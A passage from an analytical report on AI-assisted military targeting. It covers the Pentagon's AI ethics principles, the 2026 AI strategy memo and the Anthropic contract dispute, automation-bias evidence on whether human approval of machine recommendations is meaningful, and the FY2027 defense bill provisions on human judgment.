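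Lambert's example also shows how two of the principles can conflict. Letting soldiers fix an algorithm in the field suggests they understand it and can correct it. But each change produces software that nobody has fully tested.

### Who can switch it off

The department made its most interesting changes to the "governable" principle. The board wanted systems to be able to avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of any that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department replaced "harm or disruption" with "consequences" and deleted both "human or automated" and "escalatory".

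Neither version requires a human to control the off switch. The board's wording would have allowed an automatic cutoff, and the department's leaves open who or what disengages the system. When the department adopted the principles, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said only that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence in War*.

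The board worried about escalation because opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than people could intervene. It suggested safeguards modeled on the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on stock exchanges. Deleting "escalatory" matters less for FIRESTORM because a person must approve each shot. The phrase "unintended behavior" is also broad enough to include escalation.

An operator at Yuma could stop a strike by rejecting the recommendation, but that didn't switch off faulty software. If FIRESTORM kept nominating vehicles that were already wrecked, as Magsig feared an algorithm might, the operators would have to reject each one until somebody took the software offline and went back to using the telephone. The main accounts don't say who had the authority to do that. The message that Magsig's team proposed for reporting destroyed targets would at least have helped people detect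 the problem.

### Whether the principles have force

The principles are arguably more than a statement of good intentions. The 2023 directive applies them to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memo on implementing "responsible AI" in May 2021, and a strategy and implementation plan followed in June 2022. The office of the chief digital and AI officer (CDAO) leads this work, and its *Responsible AI* describes the office's job as creating policy, tools and training for the rest of the department. Though general, the principles would also clearly rule out a targeting tool that had no defined use or that nobody could audit.

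The argument against the principles is that they don't resolve disagreements about a particular system. If a commander thinks a thumbnail and 20 seconds are enough to approve a target and a military lawyer disagrees, both can cite the principles, which call for "appropriate" judgment and "appropriate" understanding. The board acknowledged that some principles may override others depending on the context, but the adopted text doesn't specify which should take precedence. For example, an extra line of explanation on the operator's screen might improve traceability but add several seconds to the decision, and the principles don't establish whether the improvement justifies the delay.

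The objection is strongest for "responsible", the principle Coffman's answer relied on. It is weaker for "reliable", because whether the Army tested a tool for a given use is a question of fact.

When the board published its proposal, CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) argued that the hard part would be putting the principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, and found problems with collaboration and staffing. The working council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, according to a summary of the audit, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In February 2026 the office running the program had filled three of its ten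 posts.

GAO's sample of AI projects included automatic target recognition. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reports officials saying that the department's AI projects, including weapons, did not always follow its guidelines closely. A program can evidently go ahead without following them closely, which suggests that they are not binding.

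### Their standing in late 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 does not mention the 2020 principles (Department of War, 2026). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent".

The memo has a passage on "responsible AI" but uses the term differently. It bans models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services.

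A company that accepts that contract term can't hold the military to a stricter standard than the law, which removes an outside check. The term doesn't oblige the department to do everything the law allows, and a lawful use of AI could still breach the principles or the directive.

The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was about this kind of term. Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, saying today's AI is not reliable enough for such weapons. The department insisted on all lawful uses and argued that the company might limit how the military used its models (the Congressional Research Service sets out both positions). The department excluded Claude as a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, though a California judge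 had found a parallel designation unlawful (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Other parts of the January memo could weaken the principles without repealing them. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement. Because the principles are department policy, they do not by themselves protect the testing they call for from such a waiver.

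Even so, the department appears to have left the principles formally in place. The best evidence is GAO's audit, published nine months after the memo, which describes responsible AI in the present tense as the department's way of implementing them. The department also agreed with both of GAO's recommendations to it, according to Bot Mutiny. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, replaced a different document, a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security.

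Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that month to give the principles legal force, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Under the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets would have to be consistent with the principles. The bill would also require records of the targeting data, the software's decision logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough for review after a strike. It refers to the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the department could not loosen the requirement by rewriting them.

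## When approving a recommendation amounts to judgment

Approval is formal when the weapon can't fire until a person says yes, but it reflects informed judgment only if that person also has the time, information and authority to say no. Coffman's statement that a human had said yes to the target describes formal approval. The records that Schiff's bill would require could show whether a person who approved a recommendation had also judged it.

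One way to tell whether an approval involved judgment is to ask what would have happened if the recommendation had been wrong. The software at Yuma, for example, might have mistaken a civilian truck for a launcher. The operator's approval was a real check if the thumbnail was sharp enough to show a truck, the operator had time to look at it, and nobody would have held a delay against them. If any of these conditions was missing, the operator might have approved the truck as readily as a launcher.

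Few people in Washington object to formal approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote to the armed services committees in June 2026 to ask that the person deciding also have enough time and information to do more than rubber-stamp a recommendation. The letter, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), quotes Vice President Vance as saying that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines".

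### The critics' argument and the September hearing

The critics argue that AI speeds up targeting, which leaves less time to review each recommendation, and that people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. They conclude that even where the rules require approval, it can become a formality.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses made a version of this argument to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but can't write legislation. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), they said human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI reduces the time available to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

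The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists as witnesses Amanda Klasing (Amnesty International USA), Anna Mysyshyn (Institute for Innovative Governance), Steven Feldstein (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Deborah Brown (Human Rights Watch) and Joe Chapa (University of Massachusetts Boston). Chapa had flown Predator drones and led an Air Force team on AI, according to Hachette Book Group's *Joseph O Chapa*. Nobody on the list represented the Defense Department.

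Hegseth had defended the department's use of AI that spring, before the Senate Armed Services Committee. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as saying that the US has to "stay ahead" and that AI gives it an advantage in "targeting cycles", among other things. That is an argument for using AI in targeting, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about what happens to the review.

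### Whether speed shortens review

Faster software can give people more time to decide. Suppose an enemy launcher will move in 20 minutes. If staff need 15 minutes to find it and choose a weapon, the commander has five minutes to decide. If software does the same work in one minute, the commander has 19.

The commander may not use those minutes to think. ABC 17 News quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, on how quickly AI is speeding up the battlefield decision cycle. The side that completes the cycle first has an advantage, so commanders face pressure to use the saved time to strike sooner. A unit can also use it to strike more targets. If the software sends an operator a new target every minute, the operator has at most a minute for each, however fast the software is.

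In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help set priorities and put together strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). But the total doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, and planners may have studied some for days.

The premise is therefore true of only some units, depending on what commanders do with the time they save. The evidence from Project Convergence tends to support the critics, because the operators at Yuma approved pop-ups rapidly and the Army presented its short timings as the main achievement.

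### Whether people defer to machines

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports a laboratory experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the other instruments were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

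The setup resembles a fires cell, the team that assigns weapons to targets, because in both a person has a recommendation and some independent evidence to check it against. But the students had no military training, and no lives depended on their choices. They also had a perfectly reliable second source, which an operator with a thumbnail image does not. Soldiers might do better because of their training, or worse because their evidence is less reliable, so the students' percentages may not apply to them.

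Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to national security: they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave some of them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to defer to it, and the tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no pressure from a commander, so the pattern is probably more informative for a fires cell than the size of the effect. It suggests that a brief introduction to the software could leave operators more trusting than no introduction.

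Combat also provides evidence. In March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide and that their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. The case resembles a fires cell more closely than any survey does, since trained soldiers approved a real shot based on a machine's classification. But it is only one case, and the soldiers thought they were under attack. They had also checked for a friendly identification signal and received none, so bad information may explain the error as well as deference to the machine does.

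The commission added to its hearing record Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. An intelligence officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man, although the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officer's account is accurate, his approval was a formality. However, the evidence is anonymous testimony rather than a measurement, and choosing people from intelligence files is a different task from identifying vehicles on a battlefield.

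Press coverage has also linked the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to the debate over AI targeting. The strike is evidence of automation bias only if an investigation establishes that AI recommended the target and that someone deferred to the recommendation.

Together, these cases make it likely that some operators in a fires cell would defer too much, but they don't establish how often. Ordinary tests of AI models won't establish that either. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that such tests show little about how people use the models in a hierarchy and under time pressure. Rank matters because an operator with the formal right to reject a recommendation may still be reluctant to do so while a general is waiting.

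### What the approval step adds

In a hypothetical example, software recommends 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong. A reviewer looks at all 100. For simplicity, the example assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct target.

| Wrong targets caught | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no review) | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 9.1% |
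| 5 | 95 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |

A reviewer who catches eight of ten errors prevents most of the harm. Catching five halves the number of wrong strikes, which is a substantial benefit even though the check is unreliable, while catching only one adds almost nothing. An outsider who knew only that a person had approved every strike couldn't tell these three cases apart.

The rejection rate, which is 8, 5 and 1 percent for the three reviewers, is a poor measure of judgment. A reviewer who rejected eight of 100 recommendations at random would on average catch fewer than one of the errors and discard about seven good targets, and the share of wrong strikes would stay at 10 percent. A reviewer who rejects only 1 percent may be doing an excellent job if the software made only one mistake.

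To measure the value of the review, the Army would need to know what share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches and what share of correct ones the reviewer rejects. Calculating either share requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. That is difficult in war but fairly easy on a desert test range, where the Army knows what each object is. It could hide civilian trucks and wrecked vehicles among the mock targets and count how many the operators approve.

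A low catch rate wouldn't prove that the operators were careless, because an operator who studies a blurred image for a full minute may still miss the truck. Repeating the exercise with sharper images, and then with more time, would help the Army find out whether the problem was the image quality, the time allowed or the operators.

### The case for less review

Whether a weak review leads to more wrong strikes depends on what the software replaces, though critics sometimes write as if it always does. If staff working without the software would have misidentified 15 targets in 100, software that gets 10 wrong is an improvement even when the reviewer catches none of the errors. Retired Gen. Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favors AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. ARI's *Hands on the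 Trigger* (2026) also accepts that there is a serious case for military AI, including for targeting.

Software can repeat the same mistake in every unit that uses it, while tired staff officers tend to make different ones. This is a reason to keep a person checking the software even if it is more accurate on average. But Human Rights Watch goes further than the evidence supports when it calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Studies of automation bias show that human review can fail, but they don't show that AI-assisted targeting is always worse than the alternative.

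Another objection is that the critics look for judgment at the wrong moment. A July essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who sets the area, the rules of engagement, the kinds of target, the confidence the software must reach and the conditions for aborting. The essay asks whether a second person, perhaps awake for 18 hours, must then repeat that judgment by clicking "approve" in the last second. It accepts that final approval will sometimes be essential, but warns that the click may "become a ritual".

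This argument fits the directive, which lets a commander exercise judgment before any particular target appears. It is persuasive where the limits themselves prevent the likely errors, as in a stretch of empty sea where anything flying toward a ship is a missile. It is less persuasive for the imaginary truck at Yuma. The commander's limits might allow strikes only on launchers, but they rely on the software to identify launchers, which it failed to do correctly in that case.

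At Yuma, Murray had promised that a human would always be involved in a lethal decision. About four months later, at an online event in January 2021, the head of Army Futures Command said that a person might have to make the first decision when defending against a drone swarm, but that he was "just not sure that any human can keep up", according to Warrior Maven's *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans but Only on Defense*. The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible* reports that he also thought the Pentagon might have to relax its rules for such cases.

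*Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, from the Association of the United States Army, describes Murray's example of 100 drones. He asked whether a person could choose which to engage first and then make 100 separate decisions, and whether a human in the loop was necessary against a machine.

His point is hard to dispute for the drones themselves. With two minutes to stop 100 of them, one operator would have 1.2 seconds for each, which is too little for useful review. The example also doesn't clearly contradict his promise at Yuma, since shooting down an uncrewed drone doesn't normally kill anyone. The directive is also more lenient about defense against sudden attacks on objects. But the example doesn't justify a quick click in an attack on an air defense battery, which has a crew and may have civilians nearby. The Army would usually have more time there, and a mistake would do more harm.

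Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. The distinction is sensible, but formal human approval doesn't guarantee that a system only supports the kill chain. If operators approve everything the software proposes, the software controls the choice of targets in practice.

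### What Congress would add to "appropriate"

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill would write the directive's phrase on human judgment into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text essentially bans using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

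The phrase alone would settle little. In a June article in Small Wars Journal (2026), Paul Lushenko, who studies military AI, says that it remains open to interpretation, partly because some people argue that designers can build the checks into the weapon. The committee therefore listed what the systems must have. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, they would have to:

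- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safes that permit manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and department policy

The monitoring data would help inform operators, and the means to intervene would give them some practical power to reject a recommendation. But none of the listed requirements sets a minimum review time, and a supervisor on the loop could satisfy most of them. The Senate text would make it harder to field a system that nobody can stop, but it wouldn't prevent an operator from approving every recommendation.

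The record-keeping could matter most in the long run, because it goes beyond the general call for traceability in the AI principles. When pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the department's near misses included wrong recommendations that operators caught, investigators could begin to estimate how often the approval step prevents errors.

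Liang reports that the bill would also put the directive's senior review into law and have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work against enemies who adapt. But the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A separate section of the bill would have the department study whether using AI erodes essential military skills, which matters because an operator who has forgotten how to identify a target unaided would have trouble correcting the software.

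The House text is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Section 1513 of the version that the House Armed Services Committee approved would require the department to update its own policies, including the directive, taking into account many of the subjects in the Senate text. It has the advantage of covering AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That clearly includes FIRESTORM, which the current directive may not cover.

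Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for its article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department had used many such systems to plan strikes in Iran and that the House text would require some governance of them. A law that combined the House's coverage with the Senate's requirements would help the operator at the screen more than either text alone.

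Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill, S. 4784, failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Three days later, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported on a separate House bill, backed by Representatives Beyer and Barrett, that would also put human oversight into law.

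*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate still had only the committee's version. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. No agreed text had appeared by 5 December.
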